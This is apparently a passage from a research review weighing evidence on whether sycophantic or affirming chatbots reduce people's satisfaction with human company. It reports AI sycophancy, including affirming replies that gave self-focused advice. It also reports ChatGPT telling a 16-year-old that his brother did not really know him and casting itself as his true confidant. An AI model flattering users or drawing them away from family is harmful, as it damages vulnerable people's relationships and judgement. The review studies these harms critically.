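The team corrected its p-values for comparing several versions of the chatbot, but not for measuring many different outcomes. The paper reports seven outcomes about people's lives and views of themselves outside the chats: the six in the table other than the preference for advice, and emotional wellbeing. Only satisfaction differed significantly. If affirmation had no effect on any of the seven, and they were unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.022 would be:

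1 − (1 − 0.022)⁷ ≈ 0.14

A false alarm is therefore a realistic possibility, though not the likeliest explanation.

The team also used a simpler statistical model than planned for all the weekly results. The planned model allowed each person's ratings to change at their own rate, and the plan included the simpler one as a fallback. The simpler model can make trends over time look more certain than they are. This matters less for the satisfaction result, which is a difference between averages over the three weeks.

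The choice of topics is a bigger limitation. All 16 involved someone who had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. The team chose these topics because uncritical support can do harm there, and because affirming replies differ most from neutral ones. That was a sensible way to look for an effect, but the effect is probably smaller for someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes and spreadsheets.

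Discussing these topics with an affirming chatbot could also lower satisfaction in another way. An analysis of the chatbots' replies found that the affirming version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice. People with the affirming version also said they were more likely to follow its advice. Suppose a man asks whether he can get out of helping his brother move house, and the chatbot tells him that he deserves a weekend to himself. If he cancels, his brother may be cool towards him at dinner. He would then report a less satisfying week because the dinner was worse, even though his standard for dinners hadn't risen.

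### Lower than what?

A difference in satisfaction between people who used an affirming chatbot and people who used a neutral one could mean different things, depending on how satisfied they would have been without a chatbot. If they would have averaged 5.70, the affirming chatbot lowered satisfaction and the neutral one had no effect. If they would have averaged 5.51, the affirming chatbot had no effect and the neutral one raised satisfaction. If they would have averaged 5.90, both lowered satisfaction, and the affirming one lowered it more.

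The group without a chatbot could have settled this, but the paper gives no satisfaction result for it. That group completed only the first and last surveys, and the paper describes satisfaction as something measured each session or week, in addition to those surveys, so its members may never have been asked about it. For the same reason, 5.51 and 5.70 are averages during the three weeks, with no known starting point to compare them with.

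A neutral chatbot may well help. If it lays out several perspectives on a quarrel, the woman might be more patient with her sister, and their next visit might go better. But *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly more satisfied with their social interactions, by 0.14 standard deviations compared with a group that gave it up for a day. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and most participants used AI for practical tasks. This is weak evidence that using AI at all makes human company a little less satisfying, and therefore that the neutral chatbot wasn't simply helping people.

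Accounts of the research often leave out that sycophantic AI was compared with neutral AI. Techno Sapiens reports lower satisfaction among "those in the AI condition", which makes it sound as if people with any chatbot did worse than people without one. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) repeats the finding that sycophantic AI makes human interaction less satisfying over time, without mentioning the comparison. The words "over time" may also mislead, because the original paper reports an average difference across three weeks and doesn't report that the difference grew from week to week.

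The team also did not measure satisfaction again after people had stopped using the chatbot, so the result could reflect either recalibration or a brief contrast that returned with each conversation.

### Did the chatbot raise the bar?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether satisfaction was lower because the chatbot had turned people against those they had complained about. In a further experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with one of the chatbots. Compared with the neutral version, the affirming one didn't lead people to blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's point of view.

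Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies made people feel more in the right than disapproving replies did. The new result suggests that some of that difference came from the disapproving replies. But that result covers only a single conversation, and resentment might take longer to build.

The team's explanation is that the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends and family did. On average, people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the affirming group, the gap was only 0.13 points, still in favor of other people. This fits only the weaker version of the claim, in which a chatbot raises people's standards by coming close to good company.

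To test the explanation, the team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some third variable, here the lead. It multiplies two numbers. The first is how much affirmation reduced the lead, which was 0.43 points. The second is how much satisfaction goes with each point of lead among people who had the same chatbot, which works out at about 0.18. So:

0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08

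That is 41% of the 0.19-point drop in satisfaction. The team concluded that satisfaction fell because of how close the AI came to the people in participants' lives.

The trouble is that the lead is one rating minus another:

lead = feeling understood by people − feeling understood by AI

Someone who feels understood by her friends is likely to be satisfied with their company, whatever she thinks of chatbots. The lead therefore predicts satisfaction partly because it includes her rating of those friends.

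This alone could produce the published result. Suppose that each extra point of feeling understood by people is associated with 0.36 more points of satisfaction, and that feeling understood by AI makes no difference to satisfaction. If the two ratings vary equally from person to person, each point of the lead is associated with half as much satisfaction, or 0.18 points. The affirming chatbot still shrinks the lead by 0.43, because people feel more understood by it. The analysis would then attribute 0.08 points of the drop in satisfaction to the smaller lead, even though something else caused the entire drop.

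Feeling understood by the AI didn't explain the drop in satisfaction on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison with people is what matters, but we would see the same result if the chatbot's understanding had no effect on satisfaction. Their reading could still be right, because some people rate everything highly, including their friends, their chatbot and their social life, and this would hide any harm from feeling understood by the AI.

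A better analysis would enter the ratings for friends and the AI separately. It would test whether, among people who feel equally understood by their friends, those who feel more understood by the AI are less satisfied with their friends' company. Other researchers can run this analysis because the team has made its data public. The results still wouldn't show which came first, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel understood by their friends. A bad week with friends could lower both the friends' lead over the AI and satisfaction with their company.

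After accounting for the lead, the remaining effect of affirmation on satisfaction was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). But it was still about 0.11 points, so more than half of the drop is not yet explained.

### Who was affected?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of affirming AI weren't stronger among people with weaker social ties, or among those who were more agreeable or trusted AI advice more to begin with. In the three-week study, though, they report these tests only for the primary outcomes, which didn't include satisfaction. The tests therefore show that well-connected people shifted towards asking AI for advice about as much as isolated people did, but not whether one group's enjoyment of their friends fell more than the other's.

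Such differences are also hard to detect. If a study splits its participants into two equal halves and compares the effect in each, the margin of error for the difference is twice as large as for the overall effect. If an effect on satisfaction was only just clear in the whole sample, it would have to differ between the halves by about twice its overall size for the study to detect the difference.

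Some people may even react the other way, with the contrast making them appreciate human company more. A writer in Techno Sapiens asked ChatGPT about strength exercises and got a gushing reply. It was a reminder of how much better real friends and family are, since they would never say "Elite move" without irony.

Ibrahim and colleagues list the study as a working paper on their project page, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. In the most useful replication, researchers would ask the group without a chatbot the satisfaction question every week, then ask everyone again a few weeks after chatbot access ended.

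## Do people who use AI for company turn away from other people?

In the three-week trial, people who used an affirming chatbot spent about as much time with others as people who used a neutral one. But they talked to their chatbots only four times a week, about topics from a list. Someone who has confided in a companion app every night for a year may have changed their habits more, and the fourth step of the argument is about changes like that.

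### Time spent with people

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice).

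Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. We would expect this pattern if ChatGPT were displacing people and substituting fairly well for them. But both changes were tiny, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as a spell of bad weather, might have kept people at home.

Participants who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to depend on it more. The researchers assigned topics and formats at random, but participants chose how long to talk. Some might have talked for longer because they had nobody else around.

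Taking AI away from people who already use it gives a clearer answer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The two-week group interacted with more people in person than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also reported more social interactions in daily surveys, and the gap widened over the two weeks. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they worked.

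Most of these people hadn't been using AI for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so AI is unlikely to have made their friends seem dull. Some wrote that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Using a chatbot can therefore replace time with other people without making their company less enjoyable. For example, a man who asks his neighbour how to fix a dripping tap may end up staying for coffee. If he asks a chatbot instead, he misses the coffee, even if he enjoys his neighbour's company as much as ever.

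Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see people. In their written answers, about as many described little or no change in their social lives as described an improvement. Still, this is the best evidence that ordinary AI use reduces contact with people. Comparing the affirming and neutral groups in the trial of affirming AI couldn't have detected this displacement, because both groups were using a chatbot.

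### Whom people would rather confide in

Before and after the 28 days, Fang and colleagues also asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or with an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report how the answers changed:

| Topic of the daily conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
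| Personal | Fell by 10.3% | Rose by 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Fell by 5.4% | Rose by 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

This result is stronger than the one about loneliness because the people who discussed non-personal topics serve as a comparison group. They also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same questions, so neither daily use nor the questions can explain the shift.

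Shi and colleagues think people often start using AI for emotional support by accident. Someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the coworker who will receive it, and get a kinder answer than they expected. The next time they are upset, they go to the chatbot first.

On this account, people have raised their opinion of AI without necessarily thinking less of anyone else. The woman who quarrelled with her sister may have assumed that a chatbot would be useless for family trouble. Once she learns that it is quite good, she may choose it more often while thinking as highly of her friend as before. The shift in preference therefore isn't evidence that people enjoy human company less.

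In the trial of affirming AI, people became more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice but didn't spend noticeably less time with others. A stated preference for AI therefore isn't evidence of less human contact. Shi and colleagues caution that stated preferences may not match what people do.

They also argue that sharing emotions is one way relationships deepen. If so, the woman may gradually become less close to a friend she no longer confides in, even if the two meet as often as before. A 28-day trial is too short to show this.

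### Can a chatbot stand in for a person?

Choosing a chatbot over a friend might not matter much if the chatbot did people as much good. People tend to feel better right after using one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. But loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that participants may have taken the daily check-ins as a sign that someone cared about them.

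*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li et al., 2025) tested for a longer-lasting benefit in 296 students in their first semester at university. The researchers randomly assigned each student to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate the students' feelings and show that it cared.

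404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% among those who chatted with a chatbot called Sam and those who wrote in a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but their loneliness had not fallen any further by the end.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of empathy can't explain its poor result. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li suggests that the students lacked the chance to "give something back". They responded with much less empathy to Sam than to another student.

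A simpler explanation is that another student is a potential friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a third of the students in that group swapped contact details at the end. The questionnaire asked about companionship, so a student who had just made a friend would score as less lonely.

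On either explanation, Sam was a poor substitute for another student, but whether using a chatbot leaves a student worse off depends on what it replaces. A student who texts Sam instead of a classmate misses most of the 9% reduction, but loses nothing if the alternative was keeping a journal. These students had many potential friends nearby, and most weren't very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, says AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

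The trial also provides slight evidence against devaluation. Students who texted Sam didn't end up lonelier than those who kept a journal, as they might have if two weeks of constant sympathy had made classmates seem much worse company. However, a loneliness questionnaire is a crude way to measure how much people enjoy one another's company.

### Seeing the chatbot as humanlike

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) measured something closer to enjoyment. It randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The word games proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

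Guingrich and Graziano's questionnaire on social health included questions about how pleased people were with their friendships, the people they saw socially and the things they did with others. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. This comparison helps fill a gap in the trial of affirming AI, which reported no satisfaction result for people without a chatbot. But only 155 people completed Guingrich and Graziano's trial. If Replika had lowered satisfaction by as much as affirming AI did relative to neutral AI (d = 0.26), a trial of this size would have detected the drop only about a third of the time.

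After one and two weeks, people using Replika reported a stronger desire for company than people playing word games, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of turning away from them. But the questions were about wanting "someone to talk to", support or company at that moment, and didn't specify a human, so a Replika user could have said yes with Replika in mind.

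Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, for example by crediting it with feelings or consciousness, also said that it had affected their social interactions and relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. If contrast with Replika made human company less satisfying, we would expect the opposite, because people mainly compare things that they put in the same category. Those who think of Replika as a kind of person should then be the most disappointed by their friends.

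These self-reports are weak evidence, though. Some players thought the word games had a mind too, and they tended to say that the games had affected their relationships more. Perhaps some people give higher ratings on both kinds of question. How humanlike people found Replika was also not significantly related to their social health scores.

People who most wanted company on the first day were also the most likely to see Replika as humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano worry that wanting company so much makes these people more open to a chatbot's influence on how they treat others.

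### Do lonely people seek out chatbots?

Surveys of people who already use chatbots for company are more discouraging than the trials. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, and this alone could make users look worse off.

Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness and that 20 people in every 100 are lonely. If 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a chatbot for company, there will be 14 users, of whom 6 are lonely. So 43% of users will be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users (14 out of 86). A survey would find that loneliness was much more common among users, even though chatbots hadn't caused it.

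Research on Character.AI users fits this explanation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, 2025) concludes that the link between AI companionship and wellbeing depends on how people use chatbots and on their social lives offline. Stanford (2026) reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, especially those who mainly wanted companionship. Intense users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful scored well on wellbeing. Having few friends could make someone both unhappy and keen on chatbots, so we can't infer that the chatbots made these people unhappy.

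*Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for about a year. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. A one-standard-deviation difference in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person. A difference of one standard deviation in that time, in turn, went with about 0.14 standard deviations in wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing that runs through time with people:

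−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The drop in wellbeing is very small, and chatbots may not have caused it. The analysis used in-person time from the second survey only, so it can't show whether people had started seeing other people less or had always had fewer people to see.

Measuring the same people repeatedly can show which change tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

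On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. So the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small, and cautioned against calling them a spiral because other changes in people's lives could be responsible. A divorce, for instance, might make someone turn to a chatbot in March and feel alone by July. Folk also described a trade-off in which "you talk to AI instead of a person" and miss a more rewarding conversation. That would be displacement, and it assumes that people still find talking to other people more rewarding than talking to AI.

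Experiments can avoid the selection problem, but only if participants use a chatbot. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria in *Psychology & Marketing*. In their first experiment, 167 students read about using a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or robotic. Those who read about the emotionally intelligent one reported higher psychological wellbeing but lower social wellbeing. In a second experiment, with 350 students, this trade-off was larger when they imagined the chatbot in the room with them.

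Like the answers of the people who imagined eating potato chips, these students' answers are better evidence of what they expect than of what would happen. None of them had spent weeks with an AI companion and then seen less of their friends, so the main finding about offline connections is much weaker than it sounds.

### What users say about the people in their lives

*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week. When these users explained what they liked about a chatbot, they often described what they found difficult about people.

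A 40-year-old woman whose disability limits how often she can leave home valued Replika because it was "probably not going to reject me". A 45-year-old man said no human could tolerate someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A manager turned to ChatGPT when he was too embarrassed to admit at work that he didn't know something. A 50-year-old woman felt that her long-term relationship lacked attention and care, and she found both in Replika.

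People do lose patience, judge and leave, and the interviewees could have noticed this without using a chatbot. Several had also started using AI for company after a divorce, a separation or a move to a new city. Their complaints about other people may therefore explain why they sought out a chatbot, and are weak evidence that using it lowered their opinion of people.

One man came closer to what the devaluation claim predicts. He was 43 and divorced, and he stopped looking for dates as soon as he began talking to his Replika chatbot because "she can give me all I need without the hassle". He said human partners always had drawbacks, such as emotional baggage, medical issues or a pet he was allergic to. He now seemed to be judging possible partners against the app. But he had also come to believe that romance was no longer realistic after his divorce and while raising a child, so he may have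 been close to giving up on dating anyway. Because he stopped dating, we can't know whether he would have enjoyed a date less than before.

People who get used to erasing arguments with an AI may also lose practice at making up after them. The 50-year-old woman asked her Replika whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a week or two away. She was heartbroken, and then erased the conversation from its memory. With a human partner, she would have had to talk the argument through.

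Many interviewees described chatbots as a supplement to people, and some credited them with improving their social skills or confidence. But one Replika user, whose online comment Gupta and colleagues collected, complained of having hardly any time left to talk to friends. Interviews and comments show that people have both experiences, but not how often. Even people who say a chatbot is better than a person may mean that it is easier to deal with, and may still enjoy seeing their friends.

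### Teenagers

*Living with AI Companions* cites a nationally representative survey, published by Robb and Mann in 2025, which found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion and more than half use one at least a few times a month. These figures don't show that teenagers use companions in place of friends.

No published trial seems to have tested whether companion or affirming chatbots change how much teenagers enjoy their friends' company. The trials described above recruited adults or university students. Li's first-semester students were probably the closest in age, and their results were about loneliness.

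Teenagers may react differently from adults. In range-frequency theory, how good a conversation seems depends on the other conversations it is compared with. A 14-year-old has had far fewer conversations with people than a 45-year-old, so a few hundred with a chatbot could shift the teenager's standard more. Teenagers' friendships are also newer, so one dull or awkward conversation may more easily put them off a friend. But most teenagers see people their own age at school every day, whether or not they have a chatbot at home.

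A chatbot could also turn a teenager against other people through what it says, without any contrast effect. Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In one message, ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and presented itself as the friend who had seen everything. One case can't show how common such messages are. But a boy who believes his family doesn't really know him may stop confiding in them, even if he enjoys their company as much as before.

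Researchers would find it hard to justify giving teenagers an always-affirming AI companion to see whether it harms their friendships. They could more easily recruit teenagers who already use companions, randomly assign them to stop for either two weeks or only a day, and ask them to rate each meeting with a friend soon afterwards.

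## How well does the mechanism carry over, and what else could explain the findings?

When a rat moves from a 32% sugar solution to a 4% one, it gets the same kind of drink from the same tube. A woman who talks to a chatbot on Tuesday and a friend on Thursday is in a much looser situation. For contrast or recalibration to make the friend's company less satisfying, four conditions have to hold:

1. She judges both conversations on the same scale.
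2. The chatbot does better on that scale.
3. She uses the chatbot often enough, or recently enough, for it to count.
4. She judges her friend by the chatbot's standard, and not by what that friend is usually like.

### Does AI conversation meet the conditions?

The first condition probably holds for a minority of people. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth moved people 14.5 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, discussing personal matters moved them 5.7, and giving the model a memory moved them 3. The average participant still saw it more as a tool. People who confide in a warm chatbot are therefore the most likely to compare it with their friends.

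The second condition depends on the person. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random and told people which kind they had. Among those who had asked for a chatbot, people who got one enjoyed the five-minute text conversation 1.09 points more than people who got a human. Among those who had asked for a human, people who got a chatbot did not report significantly more enjoyment or perceived empathy, though they were about half a point more satisfied. An AI judge rated the chatbot's replies equally empathic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from the users.

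About two-thirds of participants asked for the chatbot, whereas earlier experiments had found a mild preference for human sympathy. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged when they expect a whole conversation. But the human partners were strangers paid $3.40 to take part, so the experiments don't show how often a chatbot does better than a friend.

Daily users easily meet the third condition.

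The best evidence on the fourth comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, which the Association for Psychological Science describes. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. They didn't rate it any lower, even though AI tends to be more supportive than people and the real conversation sometimes went differently from the rehearsal.

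This finding is evidence against a contrast effect, and it is stronger because people rated conversations they had actually had. But the preparation may have encouraged more timid people to go ahead, so the people who had the conversation may have differed between the groups. People may also judge a difficult conversation mainly by whether it settled the matter. An ordinary evening with a friend has no such goal, so comparison with the AI could have more influence on how people judge it.

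### When the chatbot ranks below people

The earlier range-frequency calculation put the woman's chatbot conversations at 8, 8.5 and 9, above anything her friends offered. Few people in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues can have felt that way, because even the affirming group felt 0.13 points less understood by the chatbot than by other people. So suppose that she rates her three chatbot conversations at 4.8, just below her human average of 5. For the human conversation she rated 5, the same formula now gives:

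R = (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.50

F = (6 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.71

J = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.61

The score rises from 0.50 to 0.61 because the conversation now ranks above five of the seven others instead of two of four. The conversation she rated 4 drops from 0.25 to 0.20 because the chatbot now ranks above it. The average across all five human conversations rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If her rating of the chatbot falls within the range of her ratings for the human conversations, the chatbot lowers their average score only when it ranks above more than half of them. Contrast therefore predicts a lower average only for people who rate AI above most of their human company.

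The trial compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one, which was rated 0.56 points below other people. If the neutral chatbot is placed at 4.4, the conversation rated 5 still scores 0.61, because the chatbot still ranks between the 4 and the 5. The model therefore predicts no difference between the two chatbots for this woman. It does predict some difference across a large group, because other people will have human conversations rated between 4.4 and 4.8, which only the affirming chatbot would outrank.

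The size of that difference depends on which human conversations people have in mind. Suppose these are spread evenly from 3 to 7. By moving up 0.43 points, the chatbot overtakes about 11% of them. Participants had 12 chatbot conversations in three weeks, which gives:

| Human conversations in the comparison | Fall in J for each one overtaken | Average fall on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 105 (every chat, at five a day) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
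| 6 (only heart-to-hearts, at two a week) | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The actual difference in satisfaction was 0.19 points. Contrast could explain hardly any of it or all of it, depending on an untested assumption.

Either way, the chatbot ranks below people on average in both groups. The model then implies that both chatbots made friends look better by comparison, the neutral one slightly and the affirming one even less. On this reading, neither chatbot made friends look worse to the average participant than they would have with no chatbot.

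But many people could have lost something even if the average person didn't. The published effect size for the narrowing of the gap (d = 0.25) implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the gap follows a bell curve, roughly 37% of the neutral group and 47% of the affirming group felt more understood by the chatbot than by other people. According to the model, these are the people whose friends should seem worse.

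If contrast is the cause, affirming AI should have lowered satisfaction most among participants who felt least understood by other people before the trial, since the chatbot could most easily seem more understanding than their friends. No published analysis seems to have tested this. The survey from before the trial asked how understood participants felt, so it would allow a fairer test than comparing people who rated the chatbot above their friends with people who didn't. That comparison would be misleading, because people who think poorly of their friends will be less satisfied with them anyway.

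One result already counts against contrast, which is that the affirming and neutral groups felt about equally understood by other people. (One version of the paper puts the difference at d = −0.08, which fits its p-value.)

### A need already met

The woman may have talked enough about her sister by the time she sees her friend, an effect psychologists call satiation. In the same way, someone who eats a sandwich at five will enjoy dinner less at six, without having raised their standards for dinner.

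Some evidence suggests that the need for company works like hunger. Tomova et al. (2020) had 40 socially active adults spend ten hours alone in a room without phones, email or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After the isolation, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier, and their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100. Their craving for food after the fast averaged 80.

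Tomova et al. also scanned a midbrain region involved in craving. It responded more to pictures of people's favourite social activities after isolation than after fasting, but only when using one of two methods to define the region.

Satiation could affect a whole week of company if the need for contact took days to return. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* found that the desire for contact grew with each hour alone, though fasting increased hunger nearly twice as strongly. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity*, mice sought out other mice most just after isolation and lost interest within the same session. These results suggest that the need returns within hours, so a chat with an AI shouldn't make company much less satisfying two days later.

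Satiation also requires a chatbot to count as company. Gardner, Pickett and Knowles (2005) used the term "social snacking" to describe how people tide themselves over with reminders of those they love. Troisi and Gabriel (2011), in *Chicken soup really is good for the soul*, give photographs and letters as examples. One-sided bonds with celebrities and fictional characters can also meet some of the need for connection and soften the effect of rejection in the laboratory, according to Murray et al. (2025) in *When do real-world rejections motivate people to seek out symbolic social bonds*.

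*Social snacking with a virtual agent* (Krämer, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing a chatbot. It found that a computer-generated character that responded sociably could reduce people's need for social contact.

Evidence on contact through a screen is more mixed. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, isolated 40 teenagers twice for nearly four hours, once with their phones and laptops and once without. With their devices, the teenagers spent about half the time in touch with others, mostly by messaging friends, and their loneliness rose less, but their good mood faded just as much. Their craving for company didn't rise significantly in either session, so the experiment couldn't show whether messages satisfy it. The replies also came from real friends, which may matter more than whether the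 contact was through a screen.

The trials of affirming AI give satiation some support, because people who had just used the affirming chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about their situation enough. But the question was about one situation, and the woman can be tired of discussing her sister and still want to see her friend. If affirming AI had met the need for company in general, people should have spent less time with others, and they didn't. In the Replika trial, users at first wanted company more than people who played word games did, whereas satiation should have made them want it less.

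Satiation therefore better explains why the woman doesn't make a phone call than why she finds a dinner disappointing. To test it, researchers could have some people discuss their problem with a sympathetic friend instead of the chatbot. If satiation is the cause, these people should find the next person they see just as dull as the chatbot users do.

### What people learn to expect

After many evenings with an affirming chatbot, the woman may come to expect a listener to start by taking her side. She may then notice the lack of sympathy when her friend asks, "Did you ever tell your sister you minded?" This could happen even if she never much enjoyed the chatbot's replies, because repetition alone may be enough to create the expectation.

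Unmet expectations can make a conversation disappointing even when no AI is involved. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, some people asked for a human partner and got one, and they hadn't just talked to a chatbot. After five minutes with this stranger, they felt less emotionally supported than they had expected to (d = 0.38).

The same experiments suggest that ordinary conversation corrects expectations quickly. People who talked to a human rated their partner 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, a large change. If the woman has come to expect time with her friends to be hard work, a few good evenings with them might change that expectation. Her recovery would then depend more on how often she sees people than on how long she stays off the chatbot.

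Researchers could separate learned expectations from contrast by varying whether the friend agrees with the woman. If she has learned to expect agreement, she should be disappointed when her friend questions her but not when her friend takes her side. If contrast is the cause, even a friend who takes her side would seem worse, provided that the chatbot was better still.

### Going back to the same listener

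Shi and colleagues call the choice of listener "path-dependent", meaning that past experience influences later choices. After a five-minute conversation with a chatbot, 70.1% of people said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% after a conversation with a person. The shift occurred whether people had first asked for AI or a human.

People may choose a chatbot again without enjoying human company any less. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who talked to the chatbot thought it offered more emotional support than they had assumed, which is reason enough to go back. People who talked to a stranger were also more willing to choose a stranger again, so the same effect can draw people towards human company as well as away from it. However, the researchers asked about future choices straight after the conversation, and they acknowledge that the preference might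 fade.

Affirmation may strengthen people's preference for AI for personal matters. In the 28-day ChatGPT study, each standard deviation increase in how often ChatGPT validated a person's feelings was associated with about twice the odds of having this preference at the end. But people who shared more problems were also more likely to prefer AI, and sharing problems gives a chatbot more feelings to validate, so the link doesn't show that validation caused the preference.

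Path dependence is the simplest explanation for why people in the affirming group became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. It doesn't explain why they were less satisfied with their social lives.

### Getting worse at company

People could also find human company less satisfying because they are out of practice, even if their standards haven't changed. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that relationships with chatbots may reinforce undesirable behaviour. Someone who gets used to talking about herself to a chatbot for an hour might do the same with a friend, who then enjoys the evening less and shows it.

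Three weeks is a short time to lose a skill, especially for people who see their friends as often as before. The rehearsal experiment also suggests that AI can help people start a conversation they have been avoiding, though rehearsing an opening line gives little practice in listening. Losing skill through lack of practice is more plausible over several years.

A survey of the woman's friends would help identify the cause. If she has become worse company, they should enjoy their evenings with her less. But if the only change is that her standard has risen, they may not notice any difference, at least at first.

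### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | When the change appears | After stopping AI | If people know it is AI | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Soon after a better AI conversation | Fades within days | Weaker, if they put AI in another category | Enjoyment |
| Recalibration | Over weeks or months | Lasts | Weaker, for the same reason | Enjoyment, perhaps choice |
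| Satiation | Straight after any satisfying talk | Fades within hours or a day | Weaker, if they need a person to be there | Desire for company, and enjoyment briefly |
| Learned expectations | Over repeated conversations | Fades as they talk to people | Weaker, if they expect different things of machines | Enjoyment, mainly when friends push back |
| Path dependence | After one conversation | Fades or reverses as they confide in people | Still occurs | Choice |
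| Loss of practice | Over months or years | Lasts until they regain the skill | No difference | Enjoyment, on both sides |

The timings are partly guesses, since most of these explanations have only been tested in rats, in the laboratory or over a few weeks. The prediction about labels is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because it is nearly the same for four of the six.

How quickly satisfaction recovers is more informative. If it returns the next day, satiation is the most likely cause. If it returns after a few days, even for people who have seen nobody in the meantime, contrast is more likely than learned expectations. If it stays low for months, the main candidates are recalibration and loss of practice, and the friends' own ratings could help tell them apart.

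More than one explanation may be true. Path dependence could lead the woman to confide in the chatbot every night. That would regularly renew the contrast between the chatbot and other people, and leave her less practised at confiding in anyone else.

### Friends aren't sugar water

Friends adapt to each other, whereas a 4% sugar solution stays at 4% whatever the rat does. If the woman bristles at a question, her friend may put it more gently next time, and the evening may go so well that nobody could tell her standard had risen. Or the friend may get tired of being careful and stop asking, in which case the woman's evenings get worse because her friend has changed, not because she judges them differently.

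Human company also meets several needs, and a chatbot competes for only some of them. Suppose that feeling understood makes up a quarter of what the woman gets from an evening with her friend, and the rest is food, jokes and gossip. If the chatbot lowers her score for feeling understood from 0.50 to 0.31 and leaves the rest at 0.50, her score for the whole evening falls only to 0.45. The drop would be larger for someone whose friendships consist mostly of talking through problems.

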